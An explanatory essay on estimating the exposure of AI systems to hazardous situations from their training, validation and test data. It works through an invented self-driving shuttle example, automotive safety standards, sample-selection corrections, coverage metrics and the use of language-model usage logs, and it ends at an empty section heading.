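# Estimating the probability of hazardous situations for AI systems from their training data

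## What is being estimated and why

A hazard analysis is a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm. For a system that learned its behaviour from data, the result is usually a list of situations in which it might fail, such as low sun shining into a camera, a skin tone that was rare in a cancer classifier's training data, or an unusual way of asking a chatbot for help. Someone then has to judge how likely each situation is in order to decide where to focus testing. One source of evidence is the data developers used to build and check the system. If the data came from the environment where the system will operate, they give some record of how often things happen there, and an analyst can compare each listed situation with that record. Most methods for doing this come from automated driving.

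Developers usually divide their data into three parts. They fit the model to the training data, use the validation data to choose between versions and settings, and hold back the test data for a final measurement on examples that played no part in the building. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, a benchmark made from industrial hazard analyses, split 3,000 cases into 1,600 for training, 400 for validation and 1,000 for testing. The three parts together are the development data. (Safety engineers also use "validation" in another sense, for showing that a finished system is acceptably safe.)

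In this hypothetical example with invented numbers, a self-driving urban shuttle uses a camera-based detector to find people in the road. Its developers recorded 10,000 hours of driving, cut the recordings into 3,600,000 ten-second clips, and kept 120,000 of them (one in thirty) as development data. Their hazard analysis lists a wheelchair user crossing the road at night in rain.

That crossing is a situation, or scenario, which means a described set of circumstances that an AI system may meet. It is a hazardous situation because a system failure there can lead to harm. If the detector misses the person, the shuttle may not brake, whereas a detector that drops out for a second on an empty road hurts nobody. Exposure is how often the situation occurs in use. The failure rate in the situation is the probability that the system fails, given that the situation occurs.

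### Exposure times failure rate

The two quantities combine in a simple product:

frequency of hazardous failures = exposure × failure rate in the situation

Suppose, for illustration, that the shuttle meets a wheelchair user crossing at night in rain once in 1,000 hours, and that the detector misses one such person in 100. Hazardous failures would then occur once in 100,000 hours. A fleet of 100 shuttles, each running 5,000 hours a year, would have about five such failures a year. The resulting harm also depends on the chance that nobody averts the collision (an attendant might brake, or the wheelchair user might stop) and on how severe the injury is if it isn't averted. If four in five of these failures end without a collision, the fleet has about one collision a year.

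Exposure and failure rate need different evidence. Engineers can measure a failure rate by staging crossings on a test track, but staged crossings don't show how often real ones happen. In *Towards a Quantitative SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, Putze (2023) considered ice plates on the roof of a truck ahead. (SOTIF stands for "safety of the intended functionality", the subject of the standard ISO 21448.) Test tracks and simulation could both provide the probability that the automated vehicle behaves dangerously when the ice is present, but not the probability of the ice itself. Traffic data couldn't provide that either, presumably because ordinary traffic recordings seldom show what is on a truck's roof.

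A full safety argument has to add up many such products. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, proposed the following bound on the probability of a given harm H:

P(H) ≤ sum of P(T) × P(B | T) × P(E | B, T) × P(H | E, B, T)

Here T is a triggering condition such as the ice, B is the hazardous behaviour it sets off, and E is the hazardous event, in which that behaviour occurs in circumstances where it can hurt someone. The vertical bar means "given". The sum runs over all known combinations of T, B and E, and it is an upper bound because it double-counts cases in which two combinations occur together. The bound holds only if no unidentified combination causes the harm, which is a large assumption. For the shuttle, night and rain are the triggering conditions and the person in the road makes a missed detection dangerous,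 so exposure means how often all three occur together.

Exposure depends on the system's behavior as well as on the world. Putze and colleagues point out that a vehicle's route planning changes which scenarios it encounters. A shuttle whose route passes a rehabilitation clinic will encounter more wheelchair users than the same shuttle on a ring road.

### Fixing the unit

Multiplying exposure by failure rate gives a correct result only if both use the same unit, and analysts can choose among several. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) allows exposure to be stated either as a frequency, such as once per hour, or as a duration, such as 1% of driving time. According to the consultancy Kugler Maag, duration is the better measure when a fault does damage at once, as when the headlights go out during a night drive. Frequency is better when a fault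 stays hidden until the part is needed, as with a dead airbag in a crash.

Mixing the forms produces errors that are easy to overlook. Assume again one crossing in 1,000 hours, and suppose it lasts ten seconds. Crossings then take up one part in 360,000 of the time. But a ten-second crossing will normally straddle two of the shuttle's ten-second clips, so one clip in 180,000 shows a crossing. An analyst who multiplies this share by a failure rate per crossing, and then by the 360 clips in an hour, gets two hazardous failures in 100,000 hours instead of one, because the calculation counts each crossing once for every clip it appears in.

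Another option is to count hazardous events per unit of distance. *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (2017) does this on the grounds that a test over a fixed distance is less ambiguous. Converting to hours requires the speed, which for a city shuttle varies with traffic. For a language model, the natural unit is the request or the conversation. These differ too, because a user who rephrases a dangerous question ten times in one conversation has made ten requests.

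### Why lists of hazards come without frequencies

Language models can now easily write long lists of hazards, but without trustworthy frequencies. Wu and colleagues gave nine models real cases from car manufacturers' hazard analyses, all involving unintended drive force, and compared the output with that of certified safety engineers. When the models were not asked to reason aloud first, every one scored above 0.95 out of 1 for naming the people at risk. For exposure, scores lay between 0.13 and 0.32 across all models, with or without that request. The measure, macro-F1, gives each exposure class equal weight, so a model cannot do well by always choosing the most common class. The benchmark's correct answers are expert ratings, so a low score shows disagreement with engineers, not with measured frequencies.

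Other work says openly that it does not estimate likelihood. Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues (2026), in *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems*, state that their generator does not predict how likely an event is. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, built a risk framework for AI that ranks hazards by probability and severity, but left determining likelihood outside the paper's scope. One illustrative entry, on biased output from a language model, has the likelihood "occasional", between 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹, with no unit. A probability in that range per completion would describe a very different system from the same probability per year of service. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), it is still unclear even which hazardous events a safety analysis of a frontier AI system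 should identify.

### What standards and regulators ask for

Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) govern most of this work in road vehicles. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a software fault. Engineers place each operational situation in one of five exposure classes, from E0 ("incredible") to E4 ("high probability"). They also rate the severity of the harm from S0 to S3 and its controllability, the ability of the people involved to avoid it, from C0 to C3. They then use a table to convert the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A to D, which determines how demanding the safety requirements are. Hazards below A need only ordinary quality management.

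The exposure class strongly affects a hazard's level. In the version of the table that the US road-safety agency NHTSA reproduces in a report on automated lane centering, a hazard with the worst severity and the worst controllability goes from level A to level D as exposure rises from E1 to E4, one level per class. NHTSA's analysts also assigned the worst controllability class to all highly and fully automated vehicles, since there may be no driver to step in, so the level for these vehicles depends only on severity and exposure.

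The classes are coarse, though. NHTSA's worked examples justify E4 by "> 10% operating time", which puts a situation that fills 11% of driving in the same class as one that fills 90%. The ratings also don't have to come from data. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) notes that engineers can take suitable values for many scenarios from standard industry tables. *A Scenario-Based Approach to Assess Exposure for ASIL Determination* (2014) calls predicting exposure one of the harder tasks in the process, and warns that the example tables in ISO 26262 may lead to values that are too high. Overestimates err on the side of caution, but they also draw effort away from hazards that deserve it more.

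ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when every part of a system works as specified but the specification or the technology is inadequate. An example is a detector that misses a wheelchair user in the rain. The standard sorts scenarios into four areas. *Conceptual Approaches to Identify the Hazardous Scenarios in Safety Analysis* (Khatun, Wagner and colleagues) describes these as combinations of known or unknown and hazardous or not hazardous, and treats the unknown hazardous scenarios as the most critical. Manufacturers must search for triggering conditions and set an acceptance criterion, which is the level of risk that counts as reasonable. They then derive a validation target, a value used to show that the system meets the criterion. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard's example of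 an automatic emergency brake, which must not brake unintentionally more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Traffic statistics give the average distance between such collisions, which is the total distance driven in a year divided by the number of collisions.

Despite such examples, the standard does not require numbers. Putze and colleagues found that its initial risk evaluation leaves out exposure and reduces severity and controllability to yes-or-no questions, and that none of the clauses on hazards, triggering conditions or validation strategy requires anyone to quantify risk. They object that the standard gives no general reason for this, and observe that a manufacturer who adopts a criterion of the form "probability of harm below some value per hour" needs figures for the component risks anyway. The standard's worked calculation assumes that the conditional probabilities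 are "known from field data", although these are what an analyst has to establish. Civil aviation, by contrast, explicitly requires the probability of a catastrophic failure condition to be less than 10⁻⁹ per hour.

The same calculation shows why it helps to split the risk into factors. It assumes that hazardous behaviours are independent events that occur at a constant rate. Under that assumption, a manufacturer would need about 300,000 hours of driving without a single instance of a behaviour to show with 95% confidence that it occurs less than once in 100,000 hours. The shuttle's developers recorded about 10,000 hours.

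ISO/PAS 8800:2024, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, extends the two older standards to AI components. Of the three, it deals most directly with development data, and a whole clause covers the life of a dataset: developers analyse the dataset for safety, derive requirements for it, design and assemble it, verify and validate it, and maintain it. Each project therefore works out from its own safety analysis what properties its dataset must have. The document leaves hazard and risk analysis to the older standards. According to its introduction, the field is changing too fast for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptably low risk.

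Regulators went further in 2026, but apparently without setting a numerical limit on risk. On 24 June the vehicle-regulation forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must demonstrate that their systems pose no unreasonable risk, according to UN News (2026), and the systems must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Neither of these two accounts mentions a maximum rate of failure or harm. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the forum that the draft rules relied more on safety management, a structured safety argument and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail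 criteria. The draft guidance does define thresholds, but GlobalAutoRegs describes them as part of the templates for reporting critical occurrences after deployment. A manufacturer who wants to show that a shuttle matches a competent driver will probably still have to estimate how often the shuttle encounters hazardous situations.

### The order of the work

The estimate for the wheelchair user at night in rain takes eight steps. An analyst who finds many clear examples in the data can go through the fifth and sixth steps quickly.

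1. Work out which population the data represent: where and when the shuttle recorded, and how its developers chose 120,000 clips out of 3,600,000.
2. Decide what counts as a match, that is, a clip that shows the same situation. A person pushing an empty wheelchair in drizzle at dusk is a doubtful case.
3. Count the matches and state the uncertainty of the count, which may well be zero.
4. Estimate the total probability of all the kinds of situation that do not appear in the data.
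5. If the full combination is too rare to count, estimate its frequency from wheelchair users, darkness and rain, allowing for the fact that people go out less in bad weather.
6. Extrapolate from milder cases, such as light rain or near misses, to the rarer and more severe ones.
7. Estimate the failure rate in the situation, and multiply it by the exposure.
8. Test the result against data that played no part in producing it, and look for what those data could not have shown.

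## Working out which population the data represent

Of the 120,000 ten-second clips the shuttle's developers kept, 24 show a wheelchair user crossing at night in rain, counting a crossing that spans two clips only in the clip where it starts. That is 2 clips in 10,000, or 0.072 crossings an hour over about 333 hours. The hourly rate would be a fair estimate of exposure if the developers had picked their clips at random, but they didn't. Few developers do, because they assemble data to teach a detector and expose its weaknesses, and hours of empty road help with neither. Before counting, an analyst therefore has to find out how each clip got into the data and which clips had no chance of getting in.

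### How selection changes the count

Mining, which means searching a large archive for cases worth keeping, usually distorts frequencies the most. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe a public dataset that the robotaxi company Waymo built entirely from rare scenarios. It holds 4,021 driving segments of 20 seconds each, in 11 groups such as cut-ins, debris and special vehicles. To show how rare such scenarios are, they ran their selection process on recent logs covering 6,391,012 miles. Automatic rules picked out 6,888 miles, or 0.1%, and human reviewers kept 30% of these, leaving 0.03% of the total. So every segment in the dataset shows a rare scenario, compared with roughly one mile in 3,000 on the road.

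Dividing by 3,000 doesn't correct the count, because the 0.03% covers all 11 groups together and the rules probably caught some kinds of scenario more reliably than others. Staff found the scenes in one group, "Spotlight", by having Google's Gemini model search for particular objects, so the group's size depends on which objects they chose. The published totals also need checking. Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, the page for a public contest on the same data, gives the frequency as below 0.003%, ten times lower than the paper's figure. The paper also puts the dataset at about 12 hours, but 4,021 segments of 20 seconds come to about 22 hours.

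Class balancing is milder and sometimes reversible. *HelloWorld* (2026) describes how developers chose fleet video for a driving world model, a system that generates driving footage. In the raw pool, 82.8% of the 40-second clips were tagged "straight road". Discarding poor images left 1,862,128 clips, of which the developers kept 497,773. They kept every clip with a rare tag, such as a tunnel or an animal, or with one of 14 moderately common tags that matter for safety, including rain, and removed some of the others. This raised the share of rainy clips from 3.7% to 13.9%. Because this step removed no rainy clips, an analyst can recover the 3.7% by dividing the number of rainy clips by 1,862,128.

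That repair doesn't work for ordinary daytime driving. The developers removed common clips one at a time, starting with those whose tags were most common, until the common tags fell to preset limits. Whether a clip survived depended on what else was in the pool, so its inclusion probability can't be looked up. They had also removed 53,441 clips, 2.8% of the original pool, for fog on the lens or glare. That makes sense for a video generator, but low sun shining into a camera is a standard entry in a hazard list, and the finished dataset can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

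The tags in this dataset are also easy to misread, because each one applies to a whole 40-second clip. A typical clip with a sharp turn contains only about eight seconds of turning, so sharp turns probably filled about 1% of the driving time, even though they appeared in 4.9% of the original clips.

Other developers balance their data by copying rarer examples. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) repeated each left-turn and right-turn clip five times, after which turns made up 41.9% of the clips. If each turn clip then appeared five times in total, turns made up about 13% of the clips before the copying. Counting each original clip once recovers the original share, provided that each copy can be matched to its original.

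Removing duplicates can make a situation look rarer than it is. Two overlapping clips of the same crossing should count as one event, but software that searches for near-identical images may also discard separate events that look alike. If the same wheelchair user crosses outside a clinic every wet evening, the shuttle records much the same scene each time, and a filter might keep only one clip out of thirty. Developers can prevent this undercount by storing, with each remaining clip, the number of separate events it represents.

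Synthetic clips add matches for events that never happened. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers can generate rare or hazardous scenes at scale to fill gaps in real data. A developer who renders 500 wheelchair crossings learns nothing about how often such crossings happen, so these clips get a weight of zero in an exposure estimate, though they may still help to measure the failure rate. Imported accident footage can't be used to calculate how often accidents happen either. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* added clips from a collection of accident videos to routine driving footage, but the number of uneventful hours that a rate would be divided by is unknown for such a collection.

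Abbaspour and colleagues also describe the "data flywheel", in which developers collect cases that a deployed system got wrong, relabel them and retrain on them. After a few rounds, the data contain many situations where earlier versions failed, so raw frequencies partly reflect the system's past mistakes.

All of this happens after recording, and no later weighting of clips can undo the choice of where and in which season to record. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (Liu, Wang and Altman, 2026) gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, hospital software trained on data from three healthcare systems. Critics later faulted it for generalizing poorly when hospitals across the United States adopted it. For the shuttle, suppose that a fifth of the recorded hours were after dark, but two-fifths of the planned service hours are. If crossings per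 dark hour stay the same, the exposure to crossings after dark will be twice what the recordings give. An analyst can make that correction because the recordings include some dark hours. If all the recordings came from a dry summer, they would contain no rain or winter data to reweight.

### Why the three splits need separate treatment

Training, validation and test data are often selected in different ways, so an analyst should work out how each was selected before pooling them. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, developers construct the training data so that the model performs satisfactorily in different scenarios, and the test data to evaluate the model rigorously across its operating conditions. Neither aim requires the data to contain situations in their natural proportions.

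Training and validation clips can even be cut differently. In *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models*, the developers cut 25-frame training clips from one of their sources, starting a new clip every five frames, so most moments appear in five clips. The validation clips from that source didn't overlap, so the same event would count about five times in training and once in validation.

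WOD-E2E has 2,037 segments for training, 479 for validation and 1,505 for testing, and some cities occur only in the test set. The organizers release only the first 12 seconds of each test segment and hold back the last eight for scoring, so a count of wheelchair users there would miss anyone who appears only in those eight seconds. Xu and colleagues released human ratings of driving quality only for the validation segments. The contest score is an average over the 11 scenario groups, so a small group counts as much as a large one. This is a reasonable way to rank models on rare events, but it doesn't estimate how well a model drives on average.

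We assume that the shuttle's developers chose their 120,000 clips first and then divided them at random, so the same weights apply to all three splits.

### Weighting by inclusion probability

The shuttle's software flags a clip when a trigger fires, for instance on hard braking or low detector confidence. It flagged 60,000 of the 3,600,000 recorded clips, and the developers kept all of them. They also kept a random sample of 60,000 from the 3,540,000 unflagged clips, so each unflagged clip in the data represents 59 recorded clips.

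| | Recorded clips | Kept clips | Inclusion probability | Matches found | Weighted matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60,000 | 60,000 | 1 | 23 | 23 |
| Unflagged | 3,540,000 | 60,000 | 1/59 | 1 | 59 |
| Total | 3,600,000 | 120,000 | | 24 | 82 |

The weighted estimate is 82 crossings in 10,000 recorded hours, or 0.0082 per hour. That is one crossing in about 122 hours, and about nine times lower than the raw 0.072. (The rate of one in 1,000 hours used earlier was only an assumption to show the arithmetic.)

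To see why the weights work, number the recorded clips from 1 to N. Let yᵢ be 1 if clip i is a match and 0 otherwise, let Kᵢ be 1 if the developers kept it and 0 otherwise, and let πᵢ be its inclusion probability. The estimate of the total number of matches is

T = sum over all recorded clips of Kᵢ × yᵢ / πᵢ

Clips that the developers discarded contribute zero, so the analyst doesn't need to look at them. Over all the random selections the developers might have made, the average value of Kᵢ is πᵢ. Each term therefore averages πᵢ × yᵢ / πᵢ = yᵢ, and the sum averages the true number of matches. Statisticians call this sum the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. It requires every πᵢ to be above zero.

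The estimate is right on average, but here it depends heavily on one clip, which supplies 59 of the 82 crossings. Had the random draw missed that clip, the estimate would have been 0.0023 per hour, and a second such clip would have raised it to 0.0141. Kish's effective sample size is a standard measure of how much precision is lost to unequal weights. It is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the 24 matches it is 82² / (23 + 59²), or about 1.9, so they give about as much precision as two matches of equal weight.

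That one clip also deserves a close look because the trigger may miss the crossings that matter most. If the detector misses a person entirely, it may register no uncertainty and the shuttle may not brake, so nothing sets off the trigger. A dataset made only of flagged clips could leave out these crossings, and the random sample of unflagged clips is the only part of the shuttle's data that can reveal them.

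Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, has used the same principle every day for over a year to measure what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the system draws items with probability proportional to

views × (risk score + a small constant)

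The risk score comes from an existing safety model, and the constant gives every item some chance of selection. A language model then judges whether each sampled item breaks the rules, and in the estimate each judgment is divided by that item's probability of selection. For the same number of labels, this method found 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone.

Their simulations also show the limits of sampling likely violations more heavily. Raising the score to the fourth power made the confidence interval 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself, because a few items then had very large weights. When they made the score less accurate, the estimates stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average, but the intervals widened by up to 63%. A poor trigger on the shuttle would likewise make the estimate less precise without biasing it, as long as the unflagged clips kept a known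 chance of selection.

*Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), which concerns safety models for drug discovery, sets out three conditions for such reweighting. Analysts must know or be able to estimate the selection probabilities. Selection must not depend on the outcome under study, given the recorded features. Every kind of item must also have had some chance of selection. All three conditions may fail when people excluded items for safety reasons. For example, if the shuttle's operator suspended service in the heaviest rain, the recordings could not include crossings in such rain, and only outside evidence, such as footage from fixed street cameras, could show how common they are.

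### When nobody recorded the inclusion probabilities

Many datasets have no record of how developers chose the items. If the raw recordings survive, an analyst can run the old trigger on them again, separate flagged from unflagged clips, and sample each group at a known rate. For a rare situation, this works better than a plain random sample, since 60,000 clips drawn at random from all the shuttle's recordings would contain between one and two crossings on average.

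If the recordings are gone, the analyst can try to estimate the probabilities by comparing the data with a reference sample whose selection is known. Pollsters do this with volunteer panels. *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025) explains the usual method, a logistic regression that predicts from characteristics such as age whether a person belongs to the panel or the reference sample. The method fails for groups entirely missing from the panel. In medicine, *RAILS* (2025) builds weights this way for a national research program of volunteers to estimate how common a condition is. A last step, called raking, adjusts the weights until the weighted totals match known population totals.

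*nonprobsvy* (Chrostowski, Chlebicki and Beręsewicz, 2025) provides software for this approach and two others, mass imputation and doubly robust estimation. Mass imputation uses the volunteer data to predict the missing quantity for each member of the reference sample. Doubly robust estimation combines prediction with weighting and is approximately right if either the prediction model or the weighting model is correct. Most of these methods assume that selection doesn't depend on the quantity under study once the known characteristics are taken into account. They also assume that members entered the sample independently, which is doubtful when hundreds of clips come from one drive. A larger dataset reduces the random error but not the bias.

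The assumption about selection can easily fail in driving data. Suppose the shuttle's developers had lost all record of the trigger but knew from weather reports that they had kept one in 15 of the clips from rainy nights. Weighting the 24 matches by 15 would give 360 crossings, over four times the proper estimate of 82. Time and weather don't account for the selection, because a person in the road made the trigger more likely to fire, so matches were much more likely to be kept than other clips from the same nights.

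It may be more honest to give a range. The shuttle's recordings contain at least the 24 crossings found, or 0.0024 per hour. If the analyst assumes that a matching clip was at least as likely to be kept as the average clip, which had a one in 30 chance, the expected total is at most 24 × 30 = 720, or 0.072 per hour. The range is wide, but the analyst can calculate it without a model of the trigger, and its upper end may be low enough for some hazards.

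Liu and colleagues derive a narrower kind of bound, on a medical model's average error in the wider population. They assume that the analyst has full data on some of the characteristics that drove selection and only means and variances for the others. Their formula weights each patient's error by how much more common that patient's fully known characteristics are in the population than in the data, then allows for the worst case over the others. In tests on synthetic data and two sets of medical records, the bound was close to the true error. Because it bounds error, it doesn't give exposure directly, and it doesn't cover kinds of patient missing from the data.

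### Comparing a whole dataset with its target

Inclusion weights correct the count for a particular situation. A developer may also want to know how closely a whole set of scenarios matches the conditions the system will meet. ISO/PAS 8800 lists this property, representativeness, among those that matter for dataset safety. In *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025), Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues at the University of Warwick proposed a way to measure it.

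They compare the scenario suite, meaning the scenarios that developers use to train or test the system, with the target operational domain, meaning the conditions it will in fact meet. They leave out any target conditions that fall outside the operational design domain. Analysts can count the suite exactly but have to infer the target from limited observations. The method runs as follows:

1. Divide each operating factor, such as weather or road type, into levels, and treat every combination of levels as a category.
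2. Count how many of n observations from the target domain fall into each category. Call the count for category j kⱼ.
3. State a prior belief about the target, made up of an expected share yⱼ for each category and a strength s, the number of observations that the belief is worth. Traffic surveys, weather archives or experts can supply the shares.
4. Combine belief and counts. The model uses a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns probabilities to sets of shares that add up to one, and the resulting estimate of each share is qⱼ = (s × yⱼ + kⱼ) / (s + n).
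5. Repeat the calculation over a range of priors, since nobody can justify a single one, and report the smallest and largest distance between the suite's shares pⱼ and the estimated shares qⱼ.

They use two distances. The total variation distance is half the sum of |pⱼ − qⱼ| over all categories. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any group of categories. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their average, mⱼ = (pⱼ + qⱼ)/2:

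½ × sum of pⱼ log(pⱼ/mⱼ) + ½ × sum of qⱼ log(qⱼ/mⱼ)

Both are zero when the distributions are identical.

Their worked example has 32 categories, formed from five factors with two levels each: weather (clear or adverse), road type (highway or urban), time (day or night), traffic (light or heavy) and speed (up to or above 50 km/h). The factors depend on one another. For instance, adverse weather has a probability of 0.25 on highways and 0.375 on urban roads. They generated a suite of 1,600 scenarios that deliberately over-represents hard conditions, multiplying the weight of adverse weather by 1.4 and that of night by 1.25, with similar increases for urban roads, heavy traffic and low speed. For prior strengths from 5 to 20, the total variation distance ranged from 0.00114 to 0.00452 and the Jensen–Shannon divergence from 0.00000 to 0.00004. They concluded that the suite is highly representative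 of the target.

Reporting an interval is better than reporting a single figure, but the example doesn't support so favorable a conclusion. It doesn't appear to use separate observations of the target domain. The total variation distance grows almost exactly in proportion to s/(s + 1,600), as expected if the suite's own 1,600 scenarios served as the evidence about the target, in which case the suite would mostly be compared with itself. The distance between the suite and the prior's expected shares, calculated directly from the published probabilities and multipliers, is about 0.106, more than twenty times the largest reported value. Chance alone would also make 1,600 independent observations differ from their true distribution by about 0.05 over these categories. The reported interval omits this sampling error because it reflects only changes in the strength of the prior. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou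 and colleagues acknowledge that suite and target data often come from the same source, and that treating them as independent can hide shared biases.

Even with good data, a small overall distance can hide a large error in a rare category. By the weighted estimate, wheelchair crossings at night in rain make up 0.0023% of the shuttle's recorded clips, against 0.02% of the kept clips. If everything else matched, this ninefold error would produce a total variation distance of less than 0.0002. A dataset with no such crossings at all would have an even smaller distance, about 0.00002. The Jensen–Shannon divergence has the same weakness, because it also weights each category by its probability. The Warwick group recommends looking at the differences category by category, but for rare hazards the ratio of the two shares is more useful than the difference.

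### Training text and usage logs

However they were selected, the shuttle's clips at least show a shuttle driving through a city. A language model's training text is mostly documents that people wrote for other people, such as web pages and books, but in use the model receives requests. The number of web pages about drug overdoses in the training data depends on what publishers chose to write and what the developer filtered out, so it doesn't estimate how many users will ask a chatbot about an overdose. Inclusion weights can't correct this, because the population the developer selected from didn't contain those requests.

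Logs of real use are a closer reference. OpenAI now takes conversations from an earlier deployment, removes the last response and has a new model write its own. These responses show how often the new model misbehaves in realistic situations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports results for kinds of misbehavior whose rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. In 8 of 11 comparisons, the simulated rate was closer to the rate after release than the previous model's rate was. The simulated rate was also closer than the rate on deliberately challenging prompts in all 4 comparisons with those prompts. Challenging prompts, like mined driving clips, help developers find failures but aren't meant to show how often failures occur.

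Outside researchers seldom have access to such logs. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users agreed to publication in return for free access to older OpenAI models. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that replaying WildChat predicts the rates of undesirable behavior in GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 to within a factor of about three on average. These predictions are crude but probably good enough to tell a common problem from a very rare one.

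Usage logs are also selected samples. People who agree to have their chats published may avoid the subjects that matter most to a hazard analysis. OpenAI notes that its published statistics on ChatGPT use, which run to September 2026, exclude enterprise customers and its coding agent Codex, and so probably under-represent business and technical use. An analyst who wants to estimate how often a coding agent is asked to delete a production database, for example, would need logs from that agent.

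## Deciding when a situation counts as present in the data

Someone had to judge whether each clip showed a wheelchair crossing to get the count of 24. Suppose three annotators watched all 120,000 clips, which total 333 hours of video and would take them about a month. The full 10,000-hour archive would take them more than two years, and a large fleet records far more than that. Analysts with that much data need software to find the matches, and when a situation is rare, the software's false matches can easily outnumber the real ones.

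### How the width of the description changes the count

Even a perfect matcher needs a description of the situation to match against. The table gives invented weighted counts for the shuttle's 10,000 hours. "Pedestrian" includes wheelchair users, and each event counts once.

| Description | Events | Per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in view at night | 180,000 | 18 |
| Pedestrian crossing at night | 36,000 | 3.6 |
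| Pedestrian crossing at night in rain | 4,100 | 0.41 |
| Wheelchair user crossing at night in rain | 82 | 0.0082 |
| The same, in heavy rain and away from a marked crossing | 3 | 0.0003 |

All five rows describe the same recordings, and the top figure is 60,000 times the bottom one. The right row is the one that describes the situation in which the engineers will measure the failure rate. If they test the detector on wheelchair users in night rain and it misses one in 100, an exposure of 0.0082 gives one hazardous failure in about 12,200 hours. Combining that failure rate with the 18 sightings an hour in the top row would instead give one failure every five and a half hours.

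A broad description is fine if the failure rate covers the same mix of cases. But an average over 180,000 mostly easy sightings can hide a serious weakness with wheelchairs, while the narrowest description leaves only three events to estimate from.

The description also needs a written rule for borderline cases. Annotators will disagree about mobility scooters, people waiting at the curb and streets that are still wet after the rain has stopped. It is best to settle these cases before anyone sees the count, and then to have two people label the same sample to measure how often they still disagree.

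### Tags and rules

The oldest way to match a situation to recordings is to tag each recording, for example with "night" or "cut-in", and search for the combination of tags that describes the situation. Anyone can read the search rule and repeat the count. ISO 34504 offers a common scheme for categorizing driving scenarios. The Dutch research organization TNO led its development, according to TNO's *New ISO 34504 provides guidance for safety assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2024). *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) defines scenario features in formal logic and arranges them in a tree, so software can list which combinations are present in recorded drives and which are missing.

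Tags can't identify a situation if the tagging scheme has no tag for it. If the shuttle's developers tagged pedestrians but not wheelchairs, no query can separate the 82 crossings from the rest of the 4,100.

Developers also use tags to check whether they have collected enough. At TNO, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, proposed this measure:

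tag coverage(n) = sum over all tags L and categories C of min(n, N(L, C)) / (n × number of tags × number of categories)

N(L, C) is the number of scenarios in category C that have tag L. Coverage is 100% when every tag appears at least n times in every category.

They tested it on highD, a set of drone recordings from six places on German motorways with more than 40,000 km of driving. They treated each vehicle in turn as the one under study and extracted 237,497 scenarios in 10 categories, from 102,308 cases of following a cruising vehicle to 819 of merging into an occupied lane. With 18 tags for vehicle type, position, speed and maneuver, coverage was 100% at n = 10. At n = 100, coverage calculated from the published counts is about 97%, because nine of the 180 pairs of tag and category have fewer than 100 scenarios.

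Coverage doesn't measure exposure, because the formula ignores any count above n. The 819 merges therefore count as much as the 102,308 cases of following. The formula also checks tags one at a time, so the shuttle's data could score 100% with many crossings at night, many in rain and many by wheelchair users, but none that combines all three. The 237,497 scenarios are also not all separate events. The 38,147 cases of overtaking and the 40,307 of being overtaken are probably mostly the same maneuvers seen from both cars.

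Three further metrics show how much of the recorded driving the categories account for:

- Time coverage is the sum over all recorded moments t of min(n, M(t)), divided by n times the number of moments, where M(t) is the number of scenarios under way at t. For n = 1 it was about 75%.
- Actor coverage is the share of relevant road users who play a main part in at least one scenario. It reached 100% only for vehicles in the same lane and within 10 meters ahead.
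- Actor-over-time coverage takes, for each relevant road user, the share of their time near the vehicle that some scenario includes, and averages these shares.

Low coverage suggests that the data contain events nobody has defined a category for, but high coverage is easy to obtain. For example, a category for having no vehicle ahead would have raised time coverage on highD to 100%. De Gelder and colleagues warn that false detections also raise coverage, so a matcher that makes many of them can score higher than a more accurate one.

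Language models can now write the rules from plain descriptions. In *RefAV*, Davidson, Ramanan and Peri (2025) gave a model a description, such as cars accelerating while changing lanes. The model combined ready-made functions into a short program that searched the tracked positions of objects on the road. Their benchmark pairs 10,000 descriptions with 1,000 driving logs, each 15 to 20 seconds long. One of its scores, log balanced accuracy, averages the share of matching logs found and the share of non-matching logs rejected, so guessing scores 50%. The programs scored 72% on automatically tracked objects and 81% on the benchmark's own annotated tracks, so tracking caused much of the error.

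Other errors came from the programs. When Davidson and colleagues had a model write programs to build the benchmark, the model often reversed a relationship, for instance by writing a program that found cars in front of bicycles instead of bicycles in front of cars. The search method also had no functions for weather or lighting, so it couldn't look for night or rain.

### Ranges of measured parameters

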